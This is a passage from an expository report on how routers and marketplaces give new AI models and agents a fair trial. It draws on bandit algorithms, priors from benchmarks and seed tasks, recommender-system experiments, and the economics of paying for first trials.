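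Recovery was slower. When Taberner-Miller restored the model's quality, its share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests, and the average score stayed at 0.863, compared with 0.885 before the decline. The hot stove effect helps explain this, because the model got fewer requests once it looked bad. Its higher price made the router try it even less often. In further runs, average quality returned to at least 97% of its earlier level within 608 requests only if the decline had been no worse than about 17%. With 1,216 requests, the router could recover from declines of up to about 30%. An operator who knows that a developer has fixed a model could speed up recovery by forcing another 20 trials.

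Like Cairn's time decay, forgetting limits how much evidence a router can build up. At a factor of 0.997, even a model that handles every request never accumulates more evidence than 333 fresh results would provide, which can show only that its failure rate is probably below about 1%. A newcomer that gets 4% of the requests never accumulates more than about 13 results' worth. Because a router with this setting would give a disaster almost no weight after 1,000 uneventful requests, operators need to keep a separate, permanent log of severe failures.

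The factor also has to suit the pace of work. Cairn's ratings count for less as time passes, but ParetoBandit's count for less with each new request. If the office checks 100 invoices every two months, 333 invoices would take nearly seven months, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. The office would do better to discount the record when it learns of an update than to wait for the old results to fade.

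*BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) deals with a different kind of change. Its system uses several models to write and improve programs for hard planning problems. A model that is useful early in the search may be useless later, when the easy improvements are gone, so BALLAD gives more weight to recent contributions. It also credits a model when another model builds on its work, and it ranks models mainly by their best results, since the search needs only one excellent program. A newcomer that usually fails but occasionally produces something outstanding should therefore keep getting work in this system, but not in an invoice office, which needs consistent results.

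### Other ways into a router

Many routers test a new model before using it, rather than forcing trials on live requests. *Federate the Router* (2026) describes a router shared by several organisations that keep their own data. When three new models arrived, each organisation ran them on 10% of its prompts, and the router could then use them without full retraining. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys other designs. ICL-Router runs a new model on a representative set of requests and uses the results to profile the model's strengths. EmbedLLM has to be retrained for every new model. GraphRouter estimates how a new model will perform from its resemblance to models the router already covers, and Xu and colleagues make similar estimates using only developers' public descriptions.

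Testing first protects users from a bad newcomer, but the results are less reliable the more the test requests differ from real ones. It also helps the router learn faster, because every model answers the same prompts. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company that sells the router, compared the two approaches with ten models. Four bandit methods that started with no data, and received only the chosen model's result on each training prompt, scored between 69.8 and 70.7 on a public benchmark that combines accuracy and cost. Sending everything to one cheap model scored 70.3, so learning from scratch gained almost nothing. Thompson sampling explored little and ended up using only about two of the ten models. The version that Bao and colleagues entered in the benchmark's public ranking started with every model's results on a set of test prompts and scored 72.1.

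These results look much worse for exploration than Taberner-Miller's, but the routers had a harder task. They had 5,000 training prompts to divide among ten models, or about 500 each, and OrcaRouter describes each request with 424 numbers. ParetoBandit uses 26 numbers and had to learn about only one new model. A router that distinguishes very finely between requests needs many more trials of each new model, because the result of one trial is little help in predicting the next.

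A router can also learn about one model from another's results. Models often share training data and methods, so they tend to succeed and fail on similar requests. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that observes the chosen model's real score and adds predicted scores for several related models. If there are ten models and each request yields one real score and four accurate predictions, the router needs about as much exploration as it would for two models. Wrong predictions can cancel this benefit, so a second version also runs an ordinary bandit that uses only real scores, and relies more on whichever of the two is doing better. The method assumes a fixed list of models. A newcomer's scores would have to be predicted from something other than its own record, and predictions based on related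 models' results would be too low for an unusually good newcomer.

Whichever method a router uses, its operator decides how much it explores. Banihashem and colleagues (2026) conclude that a platform can't leave exploration to users' own experiments.

### Capping the loss

A manager may accept exploration in principle but worry that it will hurt this month's results. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The possible losses keep it from exploring, so it can't find a better version.

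A conservative bandit guarantees, with high probability, that expected performance never falls below a set fraction of what the incumbent alone would have achieved. If the incumbent's success rate is *p* and the office accepts a loss of at most a fraction *α*, then after any number of tasks *t*, the expected number of successes must be at least (1 − *α*)*pt*. The surplus above this minimum is the office's exploration budget.

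With an incumbent that succeeds 90% of the time and an *α* of 10%, the office must average at least 0.81 successes per invoice. Each invoice the incumbent handles adds 0.09 to the budget. A trial of an unknown agent could use up as much as 0.81, if that agent always fails. The incumbent must therefore handle nine invoices to allow one trial, and its first 100 would allow eleven. If the office accepts a loss of only 1%, the incumbent must handle 99 invoices for each trial.

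Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the agent with the highest UCB score, as UCB1 would. It then uses a cautious estimate of that agent's success rate to calculate how much of the budget would remain if the agent got the next task. The agent gets the task if the budget would stay above zero, and otherwise the incumbent does. The algorithm repeats the estimate before every task, so good results reduce the estimated loss from the newcomer's earlier trials as well as from its next one. Once the cautious estimate of a good newcomer is above the 81% minimum, further trials add to the budget.

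The office could instead use only the incumbent until it had saved enough for all the exploration it might want. Wu and colleagues show that this delay multiplies the regret, whereas alternating between saving and exploring adds only a fixed amount. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to tasks that differ from one another, as a router's do.

This is probably the most useful of the policies for a manager who has to justify trials to a cautious employer. It gives every newcomer a chance, and the manager can state the worst expected loss in advance. It also favours incumbents with good records, since the budget comes from their work. An office with no reliable incumbent has little performance to protect and can explore more freely.

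### Where random trials are unacceptable

A conservative bandit limits the average loss but not the damage from a single task. If the office marks each invoice as right or wrong, a $50,000 payment to the wrong account uses up no more of the allowed loss than a mistyped date. The office could measure results in dollars instead, but the algorithm would still detect the danger only after the money was gone.

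Suppose the newcomer has a 1% chance of making such a payment on each invoice. Twenty forced trials would then have an 18% chance of producing at least one. If all twenty went well, the office could conclude only that the rate was probably below 14%. That is a large risk for very little information, and spreading the trials over a longer period wouldn't improve the tradeoff. The same reasoning applies to an agent that prescribes drugs or can delete a live database.

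Exploration also fails when nobody finds out how a task went. A bandit algorithm learns from the log, so if the log counts unreported errors as successes, the algorithm will favour agents whose errors are hard to notice. When complacent staff caught only half of the incumbent's errors, its logged success rate was 95%, the same as the better newcomer's, so even a perfect exploration policy couldn't have distinguished them. If there is no feedback at all, as with advice that nobody follows up, each trial exposes a user to an untested agent and the office learns nothing.

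In both situations, the office can often test the newcomer without giving it control. It can run both agents on the same invoices, let only the incumbent's payments go through, and have someone check the cases where the two disagree. The office then sees what each agent would have done on every invoice, so it no longer faces a bandit problem, and any dangerous payment the newcomer attempts is logged but not made. This takes more computing and staff time per invoice, and it can't reproduce work in which the agent's actions change what happens next, such as a negotiation with a supplier. For that kind of work, a newcomer needs real but limited permissions that expand in stages.

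## Starting estimates for agents without a record

How much work a newcomer gets at first depends heavily on its prior. The priors used so far treat every new invoice agent alike, but the office usually knows who made a particular model and how it scored on public tests, and it can run the model on a few old invoices. Recommender systems also need starting estimates for every new video or product, and their operators have tested ways of making them on very large numbers of users.

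### How recommender systems handle a new item

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which suggests things that people with similar tastes have liked. If two people enjoyed the same ten videos and one of them also enjoyed an eleventh, the system recommends the eleventh to the other person. This method doesn't require any information about what the videos contain, but it can't recommend a video that nobody has watched yet.

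*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting loop on a Google short-video platform with billions of users, where it locks out videos rather than agents. People can respond only to the videos the system shows them. The system learns from those responses and recommends more of the same, while much of the catalogue stays undiscovered.

A recommender can use a new item's features in place of the missing data. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system that predicts interest in a new item from features such as its topic and language. The system learns from established items which topics each user likes, then applies this to new ones. It worked better once the researchers removed each item's identity and past popularity from the data, because the system could use these to memorise which established items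 did well, which doesn't help with a new one. The number of items that reached 1,000 impressions a day rose by 3.3%, and people spent 2.6% more time on new items.

A recommender can also suggest a new item based on its maker, for example by showing a new video to the channel's subscribers. Wang and colleagues note that this helps only when the user already knows the maker.

### Reserved space for new items

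A video's features can't show whether it is any good, so Google also reserved one recommendation slot for items that were new or had few positive responses. Thompson sampling, using a prior fitted to other new items, narrowed the candidates to ten, and the main ranking system picked one. Once enough people had used an item, it was no longer eligible for the reserved slot and was ranked against everything else.

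An experiment that only splits users into two groups can't measure how the reserved slot affects new items, because a video that finds an audience through the slot will soon appear in the other group's recommendations too. Google therefore split the catalogue as well. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% of the catalogue, while another 5% of users see a different 5%. Items from the same provider stay together. *Online Matching* (2023) describes another Google experiment, which divided new videos into ten slices and explored one slice with 6% of user traffic.

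In a month-long test, the reserved slot reduced total time on the platform by 0.12%, but it increased positive interactions with new items by 2.5% and time spent on small providers' items by 5.5%. Providers also uploaded more, and this effect grew during the month.

Su and colleagues followed a similar system for three months. They counted only the responses a video received after it left the reserved slots, so the extra exposure couldn't inflate the results directly. The number of videos with more than 10,000 positive responses rose by 48%, and the number with more than 10 million rose by 54%. Some new videos were therefore good enough to become major hits once they had an initial audience.

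Showing that users benefited is harder. Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This suggests that people value a larger catalogue, but hiding established videos at random differs from failing to discover new ones. In a more direct six-week test, the researchers added a form of Thompson sampling to the main ranking system for 0.3% of traffic. Both positive responses to new videos and the number of satisfied daily users rose.

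Splitting the catalogue can itself distort the results. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month experiment in which some viewers could see new posts from only 10% of creators and others from 70%. Viewers with the smaller selection engaged less with new posts and slightly more with established ones. Everyone in a split experiment has a reduced selection, so new items might do better on the full platform than in the experiment.

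### Making exploration cheaper

More recently, researchers have tried to get the same benefit from less exposure. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) started with each new short video on YouTube and looked for users it would suit, rather than starting with the user. Their system estimates each video's overall satisfaction rate and doesn't show the video to anyone whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below that rate. In a live test, this reduced exploration impressions by 20%, yet users were more satisfied with the new videos and the pool of videos fit to recommend grew by 10%. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a system with a similar aim that picks 200 users for each new upload and reserves 2% of all exposures for these matches.

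An office can form a starting estimate of a new agent by trying it on the work it is meant for. If a model built for document processing fails at negotiating with suppliers, that is little evidence of how it would handle invoices.

*Towards Sustainable Growth* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Taobao's search system estimates the value of early exposure. The system predicts a new product's daily orders in the week after its first 30 days, with and without one early click. It then favours products for which a click should make a large difference. In live tests over two months, sales of new products rose by 5.3% and total sales through search rose by 0.3%. The estimates of a click's value could be wrong, because products that attract early clicks may be better to begin with. The system also changed how search finds products, which may account for some of the increase in sales.

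A poorly chosen prior makes exploration wasteful. The gaming platform Roblox uses Thompson sampling to choose between thumbnail images that advertise each game. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, point out that the flat prior gives a new thumbnail an estimated success rate of 50%, though real rates are far lower. Roblox's results arrive three to seven hours late, so a bad thumbnail can take up a lot of traffic before any failures lower its estimate. Their method sets the prior so that a new thumbnail has a chosen probability of beating the current best one in Thompson sampling's random draw.

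Zhao and colleagues tested probabilities of 3% and 10% for 20 days. Under Roblox's existing method, 64% of impressions went to thumbnails that eventually lost. The new method reduced this to 52% at the 3% setting and 51% at 10%, and the share of impressions that led to a proper play session rose by about 0.2%. New thumbnails won about 72% of the time at either setting, so the smaller share was enough to identify the good ones. Roblox still chose 10%, partly because game developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and thought their new thumbnails weren't getting a fair test.

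Much of the improvement could have come from keeping old thumbnails' records rather than from the prior. Roblox's existing method also threw away those records whenever a new thumbnail arrived, and the new method kept them.

For invoice agents, the flat prior is too low rather than too high. It starts them at 50%, below the 85% average assumed earlier, so good newcomers get too little work.

All these platforms can try untested options at little risk because a dull video or an unappealing thumbnail wastes only a few seconds. Their results don't show how many invoices to risk on a new agent, but the office can use the same kinds of information to form its first estimate.

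### Benchmark scores and model families

An AI model's features include its published scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The office can turn a score into a prior by comparing the benchmark scores of models it has already used with their success on its invoices. If models that scored about 80 on a coding benchmark got about 85% of invoices right, 85% is a reasonable starting estimate for a new model with that score. Xu and colleagues warn that published scores are only partly comparable, because developers report different benchmarks and run them in different ways.

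Their system, RouteProfile, also uses a model's family, meaning its developer and the series it belongs to. It builds a network that links each model to its family and to the benchmarks on which it has published scores, and links each benchmark to a domain, such as mathematics or coding. A model's profile combines its own description with information from its neighbours in the network. The router then sends each question to the model whose profile matches it best, without using any examples of the models' answers.

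Xu and colleagues built the network from 25 models in five families and tested the router on eight of them, with 50 tasks from each of 12 datasets. Choosing a model at random gave an average score of 0.508, and always using the best single model gave 0.547. Using a plain list of the public information gave 0.532, which was worse than always using the best single model. The best network profile that needed no training scored 0.580, and the best trained one scored 0.613.

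The table shows what family and domain each added to benchmark scores in three versions of the profile.

| Profile | Scores only | With domain | With family | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, untrained | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.534 |
| Written summaries | 0.509 | 0.520 | 0.552 | 0.566 |
| Numerical, trained | 0.502 | 0.548 | 0.519 | 0.600 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that family is more reliable than domain. Adding family to benchmark scores alone improved every profile. Family helped much more than domain in the two untrained versions, but domain helped more in the trained version. Each figure comes from a single run on 600 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

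A second test was closer to a real model release. The researchers trained two routers on seven models, then added an eighth, Mistral-Small-24B, using only its public profile. With a plain-text profile, neither router sent the new model any question that it answered correctly. With a numerical network profile, in 41% of all cases the better router sent the new model a question that it answered correctly. So public information can get a new model its first work, but only in a form that the router can use. Because the network already included other Mistral models, the test doesn't show what would happen to a model from an unknown maker.

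### Seed tasks

Results on a small set of seed tasks are more direct evidence, because the new model has to do the work. *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a router can learn from such a set. The router, BoundaryRouter, chooses between a language model that answers immediately and a tool-using agent that is slower but more often right. The researchers ran both on 57 academic questions and 30 open-ended research tasks. They stored the answers and how long each took, but not which answers were correct. For each new question, another language model looks up similar stored examples and applies fixed criteria to decide whether the model or the agent should answer.

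On questions outside the seed set, the language model alone answered 64% correctly in an average of 5 seconds, the agent answered 87% correctly in 232 seconds, and BoundaryRouter answered 77% correctly in 92 seconds. Sending a random 38% of questions to the agent would have taken about as long as BoundaryRouter and produced about 73% correct answers, so choosing which questions to send gained roughly four percentage points.

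It is less clear whether the seed tasks themselves helped. Wang and colleagues scored how well the router chose, on a scale from 0 to 1. On new questions, adding the stored examples and criteria raised the score from 0.26 to 0.61 when GPT-5 made the choices, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.54 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and left it at 0.56 with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's overall averages look better because two of its three test sets consist of the seed questions and paraphrases of them.

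The invoice office can do better than BoundaryRouter because it knows the correct result for each of its old invoices and can mark the new model's answers. The seed tasks should resemble the real work as closely as possible. Bao and colleagues found that their type of router scored 74.1 when they fitted it to the benchmark's own prompts and 72.1 when they prepared it on other prompts. The higher score is somewhat inflated because they tested that version on the prompts it had learned from.

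### A prior worth 20 tasks

Suppose the office uses this information to give a new model a starting estimate of 80%, and treats that estimate as worth 20 imaginary tasks, with 16 successes and 4 failures. That weight implies that the model's true success rate typically differs from 80% by about 9 percentage points. If the office's past predictions have missed by more than that, it should use fewer imaginary tasks.

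The prior counts for half of the estimate after 20 real tasks and a sixth after 100. The table shows two models whose priors are wrong, assuming their results match their true success rates exactly.

| Real tasks | Underrated model (prior 80%, true rate 95%) | Overrated model (prior 95%, true rate 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 20 | 88% | 83% |
| 40 | 90% | 78% |
| 100 | 93% | 74% |

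The overrated model's estimate falls below the incumbent's 89% after seven tasks, while the underrated model's takes 32 tasks to rise above it. A manager who always picks the model with the highest estimate will give the overrated model its first seven invoices, get one or two more errors than the incumbent would have made, and switch back. The same manager will never try the underrated model, so its estimate will stay at 80%.

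Real outcomes can therefore correct a prior that is too low only if the office sometimes uses the model it rates lower. At first, Thompson sampling would give the underrated model about 16% of the invoices, which is enough to correct its estimate eventually. It would give the overrated model about 86%, so an inflated benchmark score can still do damage where single errors are expensive.

### A score above zero

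Some ranking systems guarantee that a newcomer's score never reaches zero. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose one called AgentRank-UC for a marketplace where AI agents hire one another. It is based on PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages by the links between them. AgentRank-UC gives each agent a usage score, which reflects how much other agents rely on it, and a competence score, which reflects how well it does the work. The usage scores, *x*, satisfy

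*x* = *αP*ᵀ*x* + (1 − *α*)*v*

The matrix *P* records what share of each agent's calls goes to each other agent, so an agent scores higher if heavily used agents rely on it. The prior, *v*, gives every agent a baseline share. The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much actual calls count compared with the prior. The competence scores follow an equation of the same form. The final score multiplies the two, with an adjustable weight on each.

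The part of the equation that depends on calls can't be negative, so agent *j* always has a usage score of at least (1 − *α*)*v*ⱼ. The same reasoning applies to its competence score. If both parts of the prior are positive for every agent, no agent's final score can be zero.

The minimum can be very small, though, so a newcomer may still get little or no work, depending on how the scores are used. In a marketplace of 1,000 agents with equal priors and an *α* of 0.85 for both scores, the minimum is 0.15/1,000, or 0.00015 of the total. A customer who always hires the top-ranked agent will never hire a newcomer with that score. Even if the marketplace assigned jobs at random in proportion to the scores, the newcomer might get only one job in about 6,700.

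Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest that customers choose agents at random, with probabilities that depend on each agent's popularity, its AgentRank-UC score and the customer's own rough estimate of its competence, plus a small allowance for exploration. The popularity term favours incumbents. In a simulation with 100 agents, a good newcomer that arrived partway through rose gradually under equal priors and faster when its prior was slightly higher. But the simulated customers already had a noisy estimate of every agent's true competence, including the newcomer's, which real customers would not have for an untried agent. The simulation therefore leaves out much of the cold-start problem.

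### The advantage of a familiar maker

The prior in AgentRank-UC can differ between agents. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest that a marketplace could raise it for agents with outside certification or a verified identity. The office could likewise give a higher starting estimate to a new model from a maker whose earlier models did well. If makers' past results predict their next ones, this reduces errors. But it also gives established laboratories an advantage over newcomers before either's new model has done any work.

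Suppose an established laboratory's earlier models averaged 92% on the office's invoices, so the office starts the laboratory's next model at 92%. It starts a model from an unknown maker at 80%, and gives each starting estimate the weight of 20 tasks. The established laboratory's model immediately ranks above the 89% incumbent and gets the next invoice. The unknown maker's model needs 18 straight successes to overtake the incumbent, and 30 to match the established laboratory's model, even if that model hasn't processed any invoices. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has only about a 21% chance of getting 30 in a row right.

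An unknown maker's disadvantage can perpetuate itself. When an established laboratory's model gets work, it adds to the evidence about the laboratory, which improves the estimate for its next model. An unknown maker whose models get no work adds no such evidence. Google's recommender would have the same bias if it relied on subscriptions to introduce new videos, since a new channel has no subscribers.

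The office can reduce this bias and still take the maker into account. It knows less about an unknown maker's model, so it should hold that estimate with less confidence. If the 80% estimate carries the weight of five imaginary tasks instead of 20, the model needs only five straight successes to overtake the incumbent. Under Thompson sampling, its initial share of the invoices rises from about 16% to 36%, because a less certain estimate gives a higher probability that the model is excellent. The estimate also falls faster if the model fails, so the change helps good newcomers more than bad ones.

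Seed tasks also help because the office can give every new model the same invoices and mark the answers without knowing who made the model. Twenty marked invoices would count as much as a 20-task prior and four times as much as a five-task one. If the unknown maker's model started with the five-task prior and got 19 of the 20 right, its estimate would be 23/25, or 92%, the same as the starting estimate for the established laboratory's model.

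## Who pays for the first trials

Public scores and seed tasks can improve the first guess about a new agent, but some office still has to be the first to use it on real work. That office risks extra errors, while every other office that hears the results learns from them without taking the risk. Economists call such a benefit to others an externality, and it leads people to try new options less often than would be best for everyone.

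### Twenty trials, one office or a hundred

Suppose the incumbent succeeds 90% of the time, and the newcomer's success rate is equally likely to be 97% or 70%. The newcomer's expected success rate is 83.5%, so each trial leads to an expected 0.065 more failures than using the incumbent, and 20 trials lead to 1.3 more.

If the trials show which kind of newcomer it is, the office switches only to the good kind, which avoids seven failures in every hundred tasks. The newcomer has a 50% chance of being good, so the office can expect to avoid 3.5 failures per hundred tasks. That comes to 35 failures over 1,000 later tasks and 0.35 over ten. The office needs at least 38 later tasks to make up for the extra failures during the trials.

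The office can still make the wrong choice after twenty trials. If it adopts any newcomer that gets at least 18 of them right, it will adopt a good one 98% of the time and a bad one about 3.5% of the time. If it never reconsidered that decision, its expected saving over 1,000 tasks would fall from 35 to about 31.

Suppose a hundred offices each expect to process ten more invoices, and an error costs $20. The trials would cost one office $26 and save it $7, so no office would run them on its own. But the trials would save the hundred offices $700 in total.

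An office with 1,000 invoices ahead of it has good reason to run the trials itself, though it would do slightly better if someone else went first. Waiting leads to 3.5 more failures per hundred invoices, so it is worthwhile only if it lasts for fewer than about 37 invoices. Heavy users are therefore the most likely to test new agents, and small offices depend on those tests even when their own invoices are quite different.

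Dendorfer and Seibel (2024), in *The Cost of the Cold-Start Problem on Airbnb*, describe the same problem among people renting holiday flats. A guest choosing between a flat with no reviews and one with fifty doesn't consider how much a review of the first would help later guests. Che and Hörner (2013), in *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, argue that publishing every result can make the problem worse and cause a valuable product to fail, because people have less reason to try it early if they will soon see how others fared.

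The newcomer also gains from a trial, so it may be willing to pay for one. In Dendorfer and Seibel's simple model with two sellers, the prospect of a review leads the newcomer to cut its first price and the incumbent to raise its own. They also cite earlier models in which sellers' pricing makes customers learn too quickly rather than too slowly. Whether users try newcomers too rarely therefore depends partly on whether newcomers can afford to compensate them.

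### Steering some users to newcomers

A platform that sees everyone's results can also use its recommendations to get people to try newcomers. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) models people who arrive one at a time and choose among options with unknown payoffs. A planner decides what to tell each of them, and because they can ignore its advice, the advice has to be worth following.

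For example, suppose a platform lists 100 newcomers of the kind described above, and one office is asking about each. The platform's own tests showed that 25 are good and 25 are bad, but gave no information about the other 50. If the platform publishes these results, no office will try any of those 50, because an untested newcomer's expected success rate is 83.5%, below the incumbent's 90%.

Suppose instead that the platform keeps the test results private. It recommends the 25 good newcomers and, in the same words, 26 of the untested ones. An office that receives a recommendation can't tell which group its newcomer belongs to. The newcomer's expected success rate is (25 × 97% + 26 × 83.5%)/51, or 90.1%, so following the advice is slightly better than using the incumbent. If the platform recommended one more untested newcomer, the rate would drop just below 90% and a well-informed office would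 ignore the advice.

The number of trials the platform can add this way depends on how much good news it has. With five confirmed good newcomers, it could add only five untested ones. This helps explain the policy that Che and Hörner's *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* finds best for a single new product. The platform over-recommends the product very little just after its release, when users know that good news is unlikely to have arrived. It gradually does so more often, then stops once the evidence looks bad enough. The platform's own research and users who would try the product anyway get the process started.

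According to Hörner's summary of *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, this policy leads to faster exploration than full openness would, but slower than ideal. In the model by Kremer and colleagues, the shortfall shrinks as the number of users grows, according to a talk abstract on Microsoft's website.

The method works only if the platform knows more than its users and they trust it to follow its stated policy. According to Hörner's summary, full openness may be better if the platform can't observe users' costs, or if users choose when to receive a recommendation. Both conditions seem likely with AI agents. An office knows better than any platform what a wrong payment would cost it, and it can delay choosing an agent. By talking to each other, offices can also find out which newcomers have never been tested.

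There is also an ethical objection, because the platform knows that the 26 offices it sends to untested newcomers can expect 6.5 more errors per hundred tasks than with the incumbent. TSE's *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), an interview with Hörner, describes the aim as benefiting users as a group, even if some bear a heavier burden. A defender could say that offices following the advice do no worse on average and that later users do better, but this doesn't help an office whose untested agent pays the wrong supplier. The secrecy would also make it easy for a platform to favour agents that earn it a commission. Labelling the trial as a trial and paying the office to take part would be more honest, although someone would have to fund the payments.

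### Paying for a first job or a first review

The best evidence that paid trials help newcomers comes from an online labour marketplace. Pallais (2014) argues in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* that hiring an inexperienced worker produces public information about that worker's ability. The worker benefits from this information, so employers will hire too few inexperienced workers if the workers can't compensate them for the risk.

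Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers herself and gave each a detailed or a coarse public evaluation. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did getting a detailed evaluation. Practice might partly explain the benefit of being hired, but it can't explain the benefit of a detailed evaluation, because both groups had done a job. Other employers evidently used the information. For AI agents, this suggests that whoever pays for a trial should publish which tasks the agent did and where it failed, as well as its overall score.

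Airbnb tried a cheaper approach, paying for the review but not the stay. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, analyse an experiment that ran from April 2014 to May 2016 on about 655,000 listings that had a booking but no reviews. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who hadn't left a review about eight or nine days after checking out. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

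The coupon raised the share of these guests who left a review from 24% to 37%. Most guests who earned it would have reviewed anyway, so Airbnb promised about $72 in coupons for each additional review. The average rating fell slightly, from 4.48 stars to 4.41, which suggests that the coupon brought in reviews from less enthusiastic guests. That should have made the ratings more representative, although guests who had complained to customer service were still less likely to leave a review.

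Each additional review increased a listing's bookings by 9.1% over the next 120 days, or about a third of a booking. But the bookings were for shorter stays, and the researchers detected no effect on total nights or revenue. Later guests were no better matched to their flats. They complained just as often, and those who stayed at listings in the coupon group booked about 1% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, after adjusting for the type of guest and trip.

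Fradkin and Holtz suggest two reasons for these results. First, most of the listings would soon have been reviewed anyway. Every listing in the experiment had found a guest before it had any reviews, and 45% had more than one booking by the time that guest checked out. In the group without coupons, 73% eventually got a review, compared with 78% in the coupon group, and the median first review arrived only six days later. Second, Airbnb showed star ratings only after three reviews, as an average rounded to the nearest half star, so one unusually informative rating hardly changed what guests saw.

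The two experiments are compatible because Pallais hired people who might not otherwise have found work, while Airbnb paid for extra information about sellers who already had customers. A newcomer that can't get work needs a first job, but paying users to review agents they have already chosen would mostly help agents that can already get work.

### Badges and fees for newcomers

A platform can also help newcomers by changing what a badge requires. The eBay reform discussed earlier made an existing badge harder to earn. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) studies a field experiment in which a large online marketplace added a new badge below its top one. The new badge was easier to earn and depended less on a seller's history, so a good seller could qualify without years of sales.

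Demand rose for good newer sellers who previously had no badge. They had more reason to provide good service and were more likely to earn the top badge eventually. But some established sellers for whom good service was costly stopped trying to keep the top badge and settled for the new one. Buyers therefore bore part of the burden of helping newcomers, because those established sellers gave worse service. Whether service improves overall depends on how much a market's badges rely on past sales. A marketplace for agents could offer a similar badge for passing a recent test on a specific kind of task.

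Lowering prices for new listings is a more direct remedy. Dendorfer and Seibel estimated its effects with a model of Manhattan's Airbnb market, in which guests learn from reviews and hosts set prices and decide whether to enter or leave. In the data, guests booked new listings 31% less often than average. The researchers simulated taxes and subsidies that lowered prices by 17% for listings with at most one review and raised them by 10% for those with more than 15. In the simulation, total welfare rose by about $339,000 a month, equivalent to 8.5% of hosts' revenue, and about three-quarters of the gain came from faster learning.

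The benefit depended on also changing incumbents' prices. When the researchers lowered prices only for listings with no reviews, the gain fell to about $21,000 a month. New hosts earned less at first, so fewer entered, and guests had less choice. Making newcomers pay for their own trials can therefore reduce how many enter.

A later version of the study considers charging new listings a lower fee, a policy that Airbnb could adopt more easily. According to Seibel's summary of *The Cost of the Cold-Start Problem on Airbnb*, this raises total welfare but doesn't speed up learning. This may be because the lower fee attracts more new listings, which then share the early bookings. If Airbnb instead passes the cost on to hosts, learning does speed up. The faster learning alone raises consumer welfare by up to 5% and accounts for most of the total gain. These results come from simulations, but they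 show that a subsidy can benefit a market without producing more information. A platform that wants newcomers to build records should therefore measure how quickly they do so, as well as how many join.

### When the newcomer pays

Newcomers often pay for their own trials by charging low prices, as Taobao's new sellers did. Airbnb advises new hosts to give their first guests a 20% discount. In Dendorfer and Seibel's model, such discounts don't distort reviews, because guests report whether a stay was good regardless of what they paid. *Harvesting Ratings* assumes instead that ratings reflect value for money, which lets a bad newcomer earn good ratings by selling cheaply.

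A bad newcomer can sell at a loss to get a good rating, or charge the same price as a good newcomer, which earns more now but disappoints the customer. The more a good reputation is worth, the more often bad newcomers sell at a loss. But every undeserved good rating makes good ratings less convincing, so the practice spreads only until both choices are equally profitable.

By then, good ratings may not be convincing enough to win customers from the incumbent, and then no newcomers enter. The market also can't admit only good newcomers, because customers would then trust every newcomer and bad ones would enter to exploit that trust. Discounts meant to solve the cold start can therefore make it worse.

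The evidence that prices affect ratings is fairly strong. In one study the paper cites, a 1% price increase lowered average Yelp ratings by 3% to 5%. The prediction about entry is still theoretical, and it assumes that newcomers know their own quality. An AI developer may not know how its agent will handle a particular office's invoices. Requiring more effort to leave a rating would discourage harvesting but also make it harder for good newcomers to get one, so the paper suggests that showing the price paid might work better.

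A newcomer's developer can also offer a guarantee, which costs more for a bad agent than for a good one. Suppose the developer promises the office $20 for every error in the 20 trials. It can expect to pay $12 if its agent succeeds 97% of the time, and $120 if it succeeds 70% of the time. A discount would cost the same in both cases. The guarantee also covers the office's losses and gives its staff a reason to report mistakes they might otherwise overlook, although they may start reporting doubtful ones too. It works only if the developer knows roughly how good its agent is and can afford to pay for the worst errors.

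Free demonstrations are another option. Harbaugh, Lee and Park (2024), in *From Cold-Start to Warm Reception*, followed 789 lawyers on LawTalk, South Korea's largest online legal platform, where lawyers can publicly answer questions from potential clients. The lawyers waited an average of 8.5 months for their first paid consultation, though half had one within 1.7 months. Those who answered questions got their first client about a month and a half sooner on average, but only among good lawyers, as judged by their later reviews.

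Lawyers with prestigious degrees or office addresses didn't benefit, presumably because clients already had a reason to trust them. The lawyers chose whether to answer, so those who did may just have been more eager to find clients online. Still, a public answer lets a client judge the work before relying on it. An unknown AI developer could do something similar by publishing its agent's complete work on a set of sample invoices, including the ones it got wrong.

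### Paying for trials of AI agents

None of these experiments involved AI agents, but they help to predict which subsidies would work for them.

Free access periods are the closest equivalent to a newcomer's discount. They remove the fee, but the user still pays for any failures. If each error cost $10,000, the 20 trials would cost the office $13,000 in extra errors. Free access is a reasonable way to get an agent tried on low-stakes work, but a weak incentive to try it on work where errors are expensive.

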